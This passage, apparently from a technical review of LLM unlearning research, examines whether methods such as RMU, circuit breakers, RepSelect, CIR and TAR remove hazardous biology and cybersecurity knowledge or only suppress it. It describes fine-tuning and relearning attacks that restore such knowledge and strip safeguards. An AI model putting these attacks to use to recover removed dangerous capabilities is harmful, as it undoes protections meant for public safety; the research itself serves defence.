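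To see how the recovery happened, Kodama and colleagues measured what share of the weight change during relearning lay along the line of the original erasure. The share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random changes to four weights would average about 0.42. Relearning had mostly reversed the weight changes made by the erasure, as Lee's argument would predict.

Two things limit how much this helps Lee. First, cosine distance ignores length, so it would miss an edit that shrank all of a neuron's weights by the same proportion. Second, these networks store knowledge fairly separately, with particular neurons devoted to particular clauses. If erasure is this shallow even here, the cause may be that gradient ascent suppresses outputs in whatever way is easiest, rather than that pretraining has mixed all the knowledge together.

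Fine-tuning can damage a model's internal representations if it continues long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But when one appeared in a prompt, the models still interpreted it correctly, and their internal representation of it hardly differed from that of one that was kept. Those representations broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

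Suppression and the slow loss of representations depend on the learning rate in different ways. Suppression comes from gradients that keep pushing in the same direction, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. The slow loss comes from random differences between batches. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for suppression and $1/\eta^2$ for the loss of representations. The measurements followed both rules across a tenfold range of learning rates. When the researchers added a strong pull toward the pretrained weights, suppression continued as before but the representations survived.

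Luo and colleagues also retrained their models on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. Models taken from between the two stages relearned the deleted rules at the upper three of the four levels much faster than a new network learned them. Models taken after the representations had broken down relearned only the top-level rules faster than a new network, and the rest more slowly. This comparison used a single random seed, but it is evidence against the strongest claim, that training after pretraining can only suppress knowledge.

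The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants a quick method, because the fine-tuning ran for up to ten times as many steps as pretraining. The drift was also random rather than targeted at the deleted rules, so in a general-purpose model it would presumably erode any ability that the fine-tuning text did not exercise. In a more realistic test, a model that had learned English and French was fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, and its representations of French began to degrade soon after. Retraining restored French immediately if it started before this degradation, but the model relearned French much less easily afterwards. The gap between suppression and real loss may therefore be smaller for natural language than for the grammar, although the developer would still have to protect everything else the model knew.

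Some researchers hold that fine-tuning makes only a small change on top of a model's existing capabilities. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which activations in the first two-thirds of a model's layers were almost unchanged after unlearning. But the long runs by Luo and colleagues show that this is not true of all fine-tuning.

The size of an edit is an incomplete measure of how robust the forgetting is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) links robustness to changing the weights that matter for the forget data while sparing those that matter for the retain data. Sondej also faults existing methods for where they make their edits, and concludes that robust forgetting is achievable.

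### Whether spread-out storage protects a fact

Lee's first premise is plausible and has some indirect support. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, comparing real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining with invented ones learned in fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning, performance on the invented ones collapsed much more quickly. This fits Deeb and Roger's result for their invented birthdays, though it measures how easily knowledge can be suppressed, not how well it survives.

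Even if the premise is true, it does not imply that only a large edit can delete a fact. A counterexample is a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the output $w_a a+w_b b$. It has to learn two facts, that the input (1, 1) should give 2 and that the input (2, 1) should give 5. Training from zero ends at the weights $(3,-1)$. Both weights contribute to both facts, so neither fact is stored in a separate weight.

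Suppose the developer wants to delete the second fact and keep the first. This takes one line of arithmetic. Replacing each weight with the average of the two gives (1, 1), and the network still returns 2 for the first input but now returns 3 for the second. Training from zero weights on the first fact alone would have reached the same weights. If the second fact had been 7 or 100 instead of 5, the averages would still have been (1, 1). The edited weights therefore carry no information about the deleted answer, which is what Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires.

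The example shows that spread-out storage alone does not rule out removing knowledge with a small weight update, so Lee's argument needs a further claim about how deep networks combine what they learn. The example does not show that such removal is possible in practice. Real language models are not linear, and nobody has a similar formula for them. The edit also depended on the developer knowing exactly which input to protect, while a language model has to keep almost everything it can do.

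In older work on memory, people who had learned a scrambled keyboard and partly forgotten it recalled more of the remaining letters after relearning some of them. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* explains why simple linear networks do the same. Each association depends on all the weights, so relearning some associations pulls all the weights back toward their earlier values, which partly restores the other associations. Lee gives a similar explanation for why a short fine-tune works.

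But the effect depends on how the forgetting happened. Earlier proofs had assumed that forgetting adds random noise to the weights. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) studied the same kind of network but assumed that forgetting multiplies every weight by the same factor $r$, shrinking them all toward zero. They proved that relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. In simulations, networks with 100 weights relearned 50 of 100 associations, and the average squared error on each of the other 50 grew by about $(1-r)^2$.

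The storage was equally spread out in both cases, but relearning had opposite effects. The shrinking also removed nothing, since anyone who knew $r$ could divide the weights by it and recover every association exactly. So knowing how a network stores its knowledge is not enough to predict whether relearning will bring it back, and knowledge that relearning fails to bring back may still be in the weights.

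Lee's argument does not explain why fine-tuning a deep network reuses what pretraining built. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for part of this. In its analysis, unlearning lowers the total probability of the answers that express some knowledge, but may leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Later training on related text can then raise the total again. The analysis's mathematical assumptions do not hold for pretraining, so it applies only to knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, and not to the pretrained knowledge that matters most here.

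### Proofs about the objective

Researchers have proved that some forms of unlearning must fail, but for different reasons than Lee's. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. These methods have no access to the order in which the model learned its training data, but two models that learned the same datasets in different orders usually end up with different weights.

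Yu and colleagues proved for linear regression that gradient ascent makes this difference grow. In the simplest case, with one weight and one forget example whose input is 1, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the difference between the two models by $1+2\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$, a difference of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. Because the models' predictions diverge exponentially, they cannot both keep matching the same retrained model.

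The researchers saw a similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had every copy unlearn the same dataset. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. Unlearning was generally slowest when the models had learned that dataset last, so how entrenched knowledge is may depend on when the model learned it as well as whether it learned it in pretraining.

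This impossibility result is valid but narrow. It doesn't apply to methods that use retain data, including gradient difference, RMU and the averaging trick above. The exponential growth also comes from using gradient ascent on a squared error, where the steps get larger as the model moves further from the right answer. The obstacle in the theorem is missing information, and a developer can supply at least some of it by adding a retain loss.

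Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, put the blame on the objective even more directly. Many unlearning methods choose a set of answers and push its probability close to zero. But a model retrained without the forget set might still give some of those answers, because other text supports them. Let $A$ be the set of suppressed answers to a question, $\rho$ the probability that the retrained model gives to $A$, and $\alpha$ the most that the unlearning method allows. If $\alpha<\rho$, then

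$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{retrained}},\,p_{\text{unlearned}})\;\ge\;\rho-\alpha .$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. It is at least $\rho-\alpha$ because the models' probabilities for the set $A$ differ by at least that much.

Suppose a developer deletes every statement that Paris is the capital of France, and a model retrained on the remaining text still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3 because the text places so many French institutions there. A method that forces the probability down to 0.01 or less will differ from the retrained model by at least 0.29, however long it trains. Suppressing fewer answers doesn't solve the problem, because the model may then output the fact in a paraphrase. For a home address that appeared on only one page, the retrained model's probability of giving the address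 would be close to zero, and suppression could be the right target.

This proof does not depend on the weights, so the bound would also apply to a network trained from random weights toward the same suppressed answers. The bound therefore supports the view that existing objectives optimize for the wrong thing, and it gives researchers a reason to look for better ones.

However, a better target for the outputs is not enough. The student in the oracle-matching experiment had almost exactly the right outputs, and it still relearned Korean quickly. Cong and colleagues' own method, EASE, trains two small assistant models and uses them to correct the main model's outputs as it runs. One estimates how much the forget set contributed to each prediction, and the other protects nearby knowledge. On one TOFU task, EASE scored 0.016 on a measure of how far the outputs differed from a retrained model's,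 compared with 0.050 for the next best method tested. But EASE never changes the main model's weights, so anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the correction.

If an improved objective can remove knowledge, it will probably have to act on something inside the network as well as on the model's answers.

### What each side should expect

Neither side has quantified most of its claims. On model size, for instance, Lee's post says only that the damage needed for removal probably depends on it, as well as on training time and the kind of capability. The table lists what each position implies. The row on model size is the most speculative.

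| | If low-compute edits can only suppress | If a better objective can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed against an oracle | The edited model relearns clearly faster, even when its outputs match the oracle's. | The edited model relearns about as slowly as the oracle, whatever learning rate the attacker picks. |
| Compute needed for removal | It grows with the amount of shared structure that has to change, and for a broad capability approaches the cost of retraining. | It stays a small fraction of the cost of retraining. |
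| Effect of model size | Larger models have more structure to rework, so cheap edits do no better on them and may do worse. | An objective that works on small models keeps working on large ones, without taking a growing share of the retraining compute. |
| New objectives under stronger tests | Early successes disappear once attackers use more data, better-chosen text or more learning rates. | At least one objective holds up against attacks that its designers did not tune it to resist. |

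## Objectives that act on internal representations

An output loss directly constrains only what a model outputs. A model can stop producing an answer in many ways while keeping whatever generated it, so several groups designed losses that act on activations in the middle of the network. One resulting method was RMU. Another was circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

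They argued that training a model to refuse leaves intact the internal states that produce a harmful answer, so a prompt that gets past the refusal can still trigger them. Countless prompts might get past it, but all of them have to lead to the same kind of internal state. Disrupting that state would therefore block even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Circuit breaking compares the activation $h$ in the model under training with the activation $h_0$ that a frozen copy of the original produces for the same harmful text:

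$$L_{\text{CB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h_0}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_0\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which falls to 0 when the two activations are at right angles. If the original activation was (3, 4), the loss reaches zero at (4, −3), because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. A second term keeps activations on retain text close to their original values. Zou and colleagues treated RMU as a variant of the same idea with a random target and found that it needed more tuning.

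In their tests, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded against Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks. The attacks included some that tampered with the activations directly, but none that changed the weights.

The small example also shows a weakness in the loss. The vector (4, −3) is (3, 4) rotated by 90 degrees. If training rotated every activation this way, the loss would be zero, but a later layer could recover all the information by reversing the rotation. Real training changes activations less neatly than a rotation does, but the loss does not rule a rotation out.

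### Protection that ordinary text undoes

Deeb and Roger's attack on RMU used facts from the same field as the forgotten ones. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that even fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, returned unlearned models to roughly their original biology scores, in most cases within 100 steps.

Circuit breaking did no better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models pretrained on filtered data that used it as a comparison method. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking. It also removed the protection when circuit breaking was combined with latent adversarial training, which trains the model while an adversary perturbs its activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Models that had never seen the hazardous text learned nothing useful about the hazardous subject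 from WikiText.

A second experiment in *Deep Ignorance* helps explain this. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers, then gave the tested models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, as we would expect from models that lack a fact but can read. The circuit-broken models did badly even with the abstract. That may be a useful safeguard, since it makes the model less helpful to someone who already has a dangerous document, but an oracle would not behave this way. Circuit breaking had impaired the model's handling of a whole topic, and a short fine-tune on almost any text might repair this general impairment.

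### Which directions an edit changes

RepSelect, which Sondej developed with Yushi Yang and Adam Mahdi, is the most direct reply to the claim that edits that take little compute can only suppress knowledge. The paper cites Lee and colleagues' doubts and offers its results as evidence against them. RepSelect uses an existing loss, plain gradient ascent, which is the crudest objective in the field, and filters the gradient before applying it.

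RepSelect filters the gradients it uses to edit the MLP layers, the part of each transformer block where much factual knowledge seems to be stored. Each weight matrix in these layers multiplies an incoming activation vector $\mathbf a$. For a single token, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of $\mathbf g$ and $\mathbf a$, where $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, so the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i a_j$. Two prompts with similar activations and similar output gradients therefore change nearly the same weights, whatever facts they contain.

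Sondej compared unlearning gradients in Llama 3.2 1B. The gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for unlearning that the capital of Spain is Madrid, but only about 0.5 with the gradient for unlearning the same fact in German. By this measure, unlearning the English sentence about Paris is more like unlearning a different capital than unlearning the same fact in German.

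The researchers used principal components to see which directions the updates favour. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On text from the biology part of WMDP, the strongest components corresponded to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or "the" and "in", while the weakest responded to narrow details, such as a laboratory system for one strain of rotavirus.

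The researchers then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning on forget data for 50 steps. They analysed the part of each update that lay in roughly the 400 strongest directions, and measured the share of it, by squared size, in the top 50. An evenly spread update would have a share of about 12.5%. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 34% for the attacker, 33 to 41% for the standard unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. The contrast was sharper in Qwen 3.5 9B, where the share was 50 to 62% for the attacker and the standard methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

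The standard methods therefore make their changes in the same places as a fine-tuning attacker. This fits Kodama and colleagues' finding that relearning mostly reversed the original erasure. The diagnosis doesn't cover RMU, the best-known method that works on activations, because RMU edits too few layers for a layer-by-layer comparison.

Sondej also says that the strong directions are shared with retain text while the weak ones are specific to the forget set. The paper's own figures for Llama don't fit this claim well, because the strong directions are more specific to the forget set, relative to retain text, than the weak ones. The ten strongest components account for 19.3% of the variance in the forget activations and 4.5% in the retain activations, a ratio of 4.3. The components ranked 300 to 400 account for 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4.

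The figures support the weaker claim that editing a weak direction disturbs less of what the model should keep, since each weak direction carries about 0.04% of the retain variance and each of the ten strongest carries about 0.45%. RepSelect may work because it edits directions that gradient descent rarely changes, and not because it has located the knowledge. Such an edit could be hard to undo even if it removed no knowledge.

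### Damping the dominant directions

The method has four steps.

1. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of removable extra weights, on the forget set for one epoch. This brings out behaviour that the model might otherwise hold back.
2. With the adapter switched on, add up the gradients over the whole forget set without applying them, then discard the adapter.
3. Decompose each accumulated gradient matrix into its main directions and damp the strongest 512.
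4. Apply what remains as a single update.

The decomposition in the third step is a singular value decomposition, which gives each direction $\mathbf v_i$ a singular value $\lambda_i$ that measures its strength. Let $c_i$ be the length of a vector $\mathbf a$ along $\mathbf v_i$. Damping rescales this length in each of the $k$ strongest directions:

$$c_i'=\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,c_i ,$$

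where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values. The rest of the vector stays as it was.

In a two-dimensional example, $\mathbf a=(5,5)$ and the two directions lie along the axes, with singular values of 10 and 2. The factor for the first direction is 2/10 = 0.2, which shrinks that component from 5 to 1. The factor for the second is 2/2 = 1, so that component stays at 5 and the result is (1, 5). Damping reduces the dominant direction's share of the vector's squared length from 1/2 to 1/26, or about 4%.

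RepSelect does this to both the rows and the columns of the gradient matrix, so each direction it shrinks is scaled down twice. The component with singular value 10 becomes 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, which makes it smaller than the component with singular value 2, which doesn't change.

A run takes between 5 and 20 minutes on one GPU, and testing probably takes up most of that time. After later trials, Sondej recommended a different version, which takes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squared singular values. On the three datasets outside WMDP, every model did better with this version than with the corresponding one that takes its directions from the forget set. This result fits the weaker reading of the diagnosis, that the benefit comes from sparing what the retain data uses.

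### Results after relearning

The main experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion parameters for each token. Three of the five datasets tested knowledge (the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and facts about ten famous people). The other two tested the tendencies to give advice on animal abuse and to flatter the user.

To limit disruption equally across methods, the researchers stopped training once the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's on 128 WikiText passages exceeded 0.01. An attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on related examples that did not overlap with the test items, and the researchers recorded the highest probability the model gave to the unwanted answers at any point. They used 30 trials per method to find the settings that best resisted this attack.

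In all fifteen combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the answer's probability after the relearning attack by at least four times as much as the best of the five standard methods, and in the median case by ten times as much. For Llama on WMDP biology, the average probability of each answer token after the attack was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for the NPO model, and 3.8% for the RepSelect model. The attack raised the RepSelect model's probability only from 2.0% to 3.8%. General ability hardly changed, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0% to 63.8%.

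The large ratios partly reflect how little the standard methods achieved. Within the budget, NPO and RMU barely changed the biology answers even before the attack, and a drop of 13 points is many times larger than a drop of 2. The tight budget was only part of the problem, though. Loosening it from 0.003 to 0.3 for Llama on biology still left every standard method above 11% after the attack. Over the same range, RepSelect fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, although it also damaged the model badly at the loosest setting.

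Knowing how RepSelect worked did not help an attacker. One attack damped its gradients with RepSelect's formula, to concentrate its changes in the directions that RepSelect had edited. Another removed the 512 strongest directions and worked only in the rest. In the biology test, the second attack raised the probability to 2.7%, less than the 3.8% from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on unrelated biology pages, or rounding the weights to four bits, recovered almost nothing. These results count against the suspicion that RepSelect merely hides its edit in an unusual place.

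The researchers also put five worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. For Llama on biology, this raised the NPO model's score from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, but left RepSelect's at 0.001. The results table labels this score accuracy, which makes 0.001 oddly low, since a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the label is correct, then, unlike an oracle, the edited model either avoids right answers or can no longer answer in this format. An appendix instead describes the score as the probability of the answer text, which would make a value near zero less surprising.

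### How strong the attack was

Relearning on the biology dataset used 282 short sentences, probably fewer than 30,000 tokens in all. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about ten thousand times as many. Sondej chose learning rates at which relearning levelled off within the ten epochs, so more passes over the same sentences would probably not recover more knowledge, but more text might. Someone trying to restore an open-weight model's virology knowledge would use every relevant paper they could find.

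Results on tendencies were much weaker. On the animal-abuse dataset, the probability per token after the attack was only about 13% lower than without unlearning. Sondej points out that this compounds over a 50-token answer, making it about a thousand times less likely (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and an attacker could use any of the many wordings of a harmful answer. On Llama, the average token probability for harmful responses was 0.178 after the attack, higher than the 0.156 before any fine-tuning.

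There is also a formal guarantee, but it covers less than its name suggests. Suppose the attacker's update is proportional to the forget gradient, and the unlearning edit avoids the $k$ strongest directions completely. Then the share of the attacker's squared update that can touch the edited directions is

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With singular values of 10 and 2 and $k=1$, the share is 4/104, or about 4%. This limits how far such an attacker can reverse the edit, but the attacker might still recover the answer through some other change to the weights.

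The most serious gap is that neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an oracle, meaning a model that never saw the facts. We know that a RepSelect model relearns less than an NPO model, but not whether it relearns as slowly as an oracle, which is the comparison needed to distinguish removal from suppression. A probability of 3.8% could be above or below what an oracle would reach after reading the same 282 sentences. Sondej's conclusion that unlearning can be made robust is reasonable if "robust" means resistant to attacks of this size, but the experiments cannot establish that the knowledge was removed.

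### Earlier and later versions of the idea

RepSelect developed from CIR, a method introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). CIR also targets the strongest components of activations and gradients, but it deletes them instead of damping them, and it takes many small steps. Its loss is related to circuit breaking and acts on the outputs of the MLP layers. It uses the dot product instead of the cosine because a model can lower the cosine by adding a large vector in an unrelated direction.

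Sondej and Yang noticed across 50 runs that the unlearning achieved before the loss on retain data rose by 0.1% survived the relearning attack, while most of the unlearning achieved after that point did not. They suggest that this explains the near-total recovery Deeb and Roger saw, since that study allowed retained accuracy to fall by up to 5%.

The pattern is a useful rule of thumb but probably not a law. The researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and RepSelect kept gaining robustness well after it had begun to damage the model. With the 0.1% limit, no standard method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers raised the limit to 3% for those methods. Their headline result is that CIR still reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best of them on biology. Because the best standard method achieved almost nothing, we can infer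 little from that ratio about how much knowledge is left.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from a different group, introduces Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Its results are clearer because they include accuracy before and after Deeb and Roger's attack. MCU removes the mean activation and the strongest components before computing the loss, so the loss no longer acts on them. It can be combined with CIR. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score 25%. "MLP breaking" is the loss that CIR uses.

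| Method | Biology: before → after attack (%) | Cybersecurity: before → after (%) | Years of events: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
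| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Changing the loss without filtering the gradient helped only slightly on the two WMDP datasets. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and MCU improved on it. The best combination ended close to chance accuracy on biology, while its MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is real progress over the recovery rates of 88% or more seen on the same kind of test in 2024.

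An ablation supports the explanation. When the researchers removed 32 random directions, accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with no removal, compared with 31.6% when they removed the 32 strongest. On biology, however, removing the strongest components but leaving the mean in place gave 35.4%, worse than CIR alone. The test sets may also be very small. Sondej and Yang tested on a fifth of 112 biology questions, so each question counted for more than four percentage points, and the later study filtered its questions in the same way.

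*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also gives a theory of why the weak directions resist relearning. In a linear approximation of training, the fraction of a change that relearning reverses along component $k$ is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. With $cT=3$, a component with variance 1 recovers 95% of the way, and a component with variance 0.01 only 3%.

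The theory suggests that these methods slow the recovery of knowledge but don't remove it. Under the formula, the weak component also recovers 95% if the attacker trains 100 times as long. The paper also argues that gradients along weak directions tend to cancel across a batch, so even a very long attack could not reliably rebuild the weak component, but the experiments don't test an attack of that length.

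### Neurons that work against an answer

Another explanation for the same failure concerns individual neurons. Suppose two neurons add 3 and 2 to the model's score for "Paris", and a third subtracts 1, for a total of 4. Unlearning could bring the total near zero by shrinking the first two contributions, or by leaving them alone and pushing the third to −5. Both edits stop the model from answering "Paris", but after the second, anything that disturbs the third neuron brings the answer back.

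In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. After unlearning with the usual methods, including RMU, negative influences had mostly grown more than positive ones had shrunk. The growth was mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

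In one measurement, they used the activations in the middle layers to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. After gradient difference, this method chose correctly only about 20% of the time in some layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Because that is so far below chance, the model must still carry information about which answer is right.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever negative influences change during unlearning, so the optimiser has to reduce the positive ones. Accuracy in the middle layers stayed near 50%, as it would in a model that had never learned the facts. The researchers retrained the Llama model on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 53% after RMU and to 15% after SSIUU. NPO did nearly as well as SSIUU, at 18%.

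SSIUU's 15% is hard to interpret. The questions have three options, and the researchers kept only those the unlearned model got wrong, so even a guessing model would start at zero. With 30% of the facts, the Qwen model recovered to 29% after SSIUU, which is better than any competing method but not clear evidence of forgetting. On TOFU's invented authors, SSIUU's score on a measure of word overlap rose from 18% before the attack to 32% after it. No oracle went through the same selection and retraining in these tests either.

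The two explanations are compatible, since a method could concentrate its changes in strong shared directions while adding opposing influences instead of shrinking the positive ones. Each explanation could be checked differently, but nobody has reported whether RepSelect's edits shrink the positive influences or only oppose them. This matters because an opposing change in a weak direction could survive a short attack and still leave the fact in the weights.

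All of these methods suit isolated facts best. They assume that common representations are irrelevant to the target. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this works for facts, whose features are rare, but fails for tendencies such as deception, whose features may appear throughout the training text. The same problem would arise with Korean in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. The training text contains so much Korean that its features would probably be among the strongest directions in the network, and RepSelect leaves those directions alone.

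## Training against a simulated relearner

RepSelect trains a temporary adapter on the forget set before it computes its edit, and other methods base the entire unlearning process on a similar step. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to recover the unwanted knowledge, and updates the main model to make this fine-tuning less effective, often repeating the process hundreds of times. These methods directly optimise what a relearning test measures.

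Let $a(\theta)$ be the weights that a fine-tuning run $a$ produces when it starts from $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a collection of such runs, with different data and learning rates, from which the developer samples. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{block}}(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model still fails to show the knowledge after the attack. The second is a retain loss, measured before any attack, and $\lambda$ balances the two. This is a form of meta-learning, which optimizes how a model will respond to further training.

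The difficulty is computing the gradient of the first term. If the attack takes $K$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\alpha$, passing through the weights $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_0}L_{\text{block}}(\theta_K)=\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H_k)\Big]\nabla L_{\text{block}}(\theta_K),$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Software can multiply by these matrices without writing them out, but it has to store or recompute every step of the attack, which is very expensive for a model with billions of weights. A first-order approximation drops the product in brackets. The developer computes an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack always shifted the weights by the same amount wherever it started.

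That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a model has one weight and the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After 64 steps, moving the starting weight by 1 changes the final weight by only $0.9^{64}\approx0.001$, whereas the approximation assumes a change of 1. The main reason to use the shortcut is therefore that it has worked in experiments.

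### From self-destructing models to TAR

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed releasing models that would give an attacker no head start on a harmful task. Their yardstick was a network with random weights. Let $M$ measure performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ be a set of $n$ training examples, and $f$ range over the fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can try. The head start that weights $\theta$ provide over random weights $\theta^r$ is

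$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta^r,D_n)\big),$$

and an ideal self-destructing model brings its average over different values of $n$ down to zero or below.

One test of this method used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies in which "they" replaced every gendered pronoun. The goal was to make the model hard to fine-tune to identify gender while keeping its ability to identify a person's profession. After 50,000 rounds of training against simulated fine-tuning, the model could still identify professions, and an attacker who searched over 50 configurations did about as well at teaching it to identify gender as with a random network. Adversarial training without the simulated fine-tuning had no visible effect on the attacker's results. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to bring the attacker's results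 close to those from a random network, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

Henderson and colleagues also noticed that on a task with two possible answers, a model can maximise its error by always giving the wrong one, which an attacker can undo by reversing the answers. They therefore measured the error only after the simulated attacker had made the best final adjustment to the model's outputs.

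*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to Llama 3 8B. Its method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), first applies ordinary unlearning with a method similar to RMU, then updates the model 750 times against simulated attacks of 64 steps. To save compute, the developer measures the blocking loss at several points in each simulated run, so that one run can represent many attacks of different lengths.

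The choice of blocking loss made a large difference. When the blocking loss rewarded a higher prediction loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but that loss was low again later in the run. TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is $\log 128{,}256\approx11.76$. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

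The table compares TAR with RMU on WMDP. Accuracy after the attack is averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Guessing would score 25%. The last column gives accuracy on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the forgotten subject.

| Subject | Original model (%) | RMU: before → after attack (%) | TAR: before → after attack (%) | General accuracy: original → TAR (%) |
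|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, while RMU lowered it by less than two. Damage to the model does not seem to explain TAR's whole advantage. With a gentler setting ($\lambda$ lowered from 4 to 1), the biology model had 62.5% general accuracy and scored 39.9% after the attacks, still 25 points below RMU.

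### How long the resistance lasts

The first version of the TAR paper claimed much more, reporting resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in tests with 28 attackers, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues reran the evaluation with small changes and found that just shuffling the attacker's data could make the defence fail.

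Tamirisa and colleagues then traced the problem to a software library that overrode the random seeds they had set, so the test attacks used only data orders that the simulated attacks had already used. In a later note, they reported that with this fixed, the resistance held for 500 steps across different data orders but varied at 1,000. In the current version of the paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

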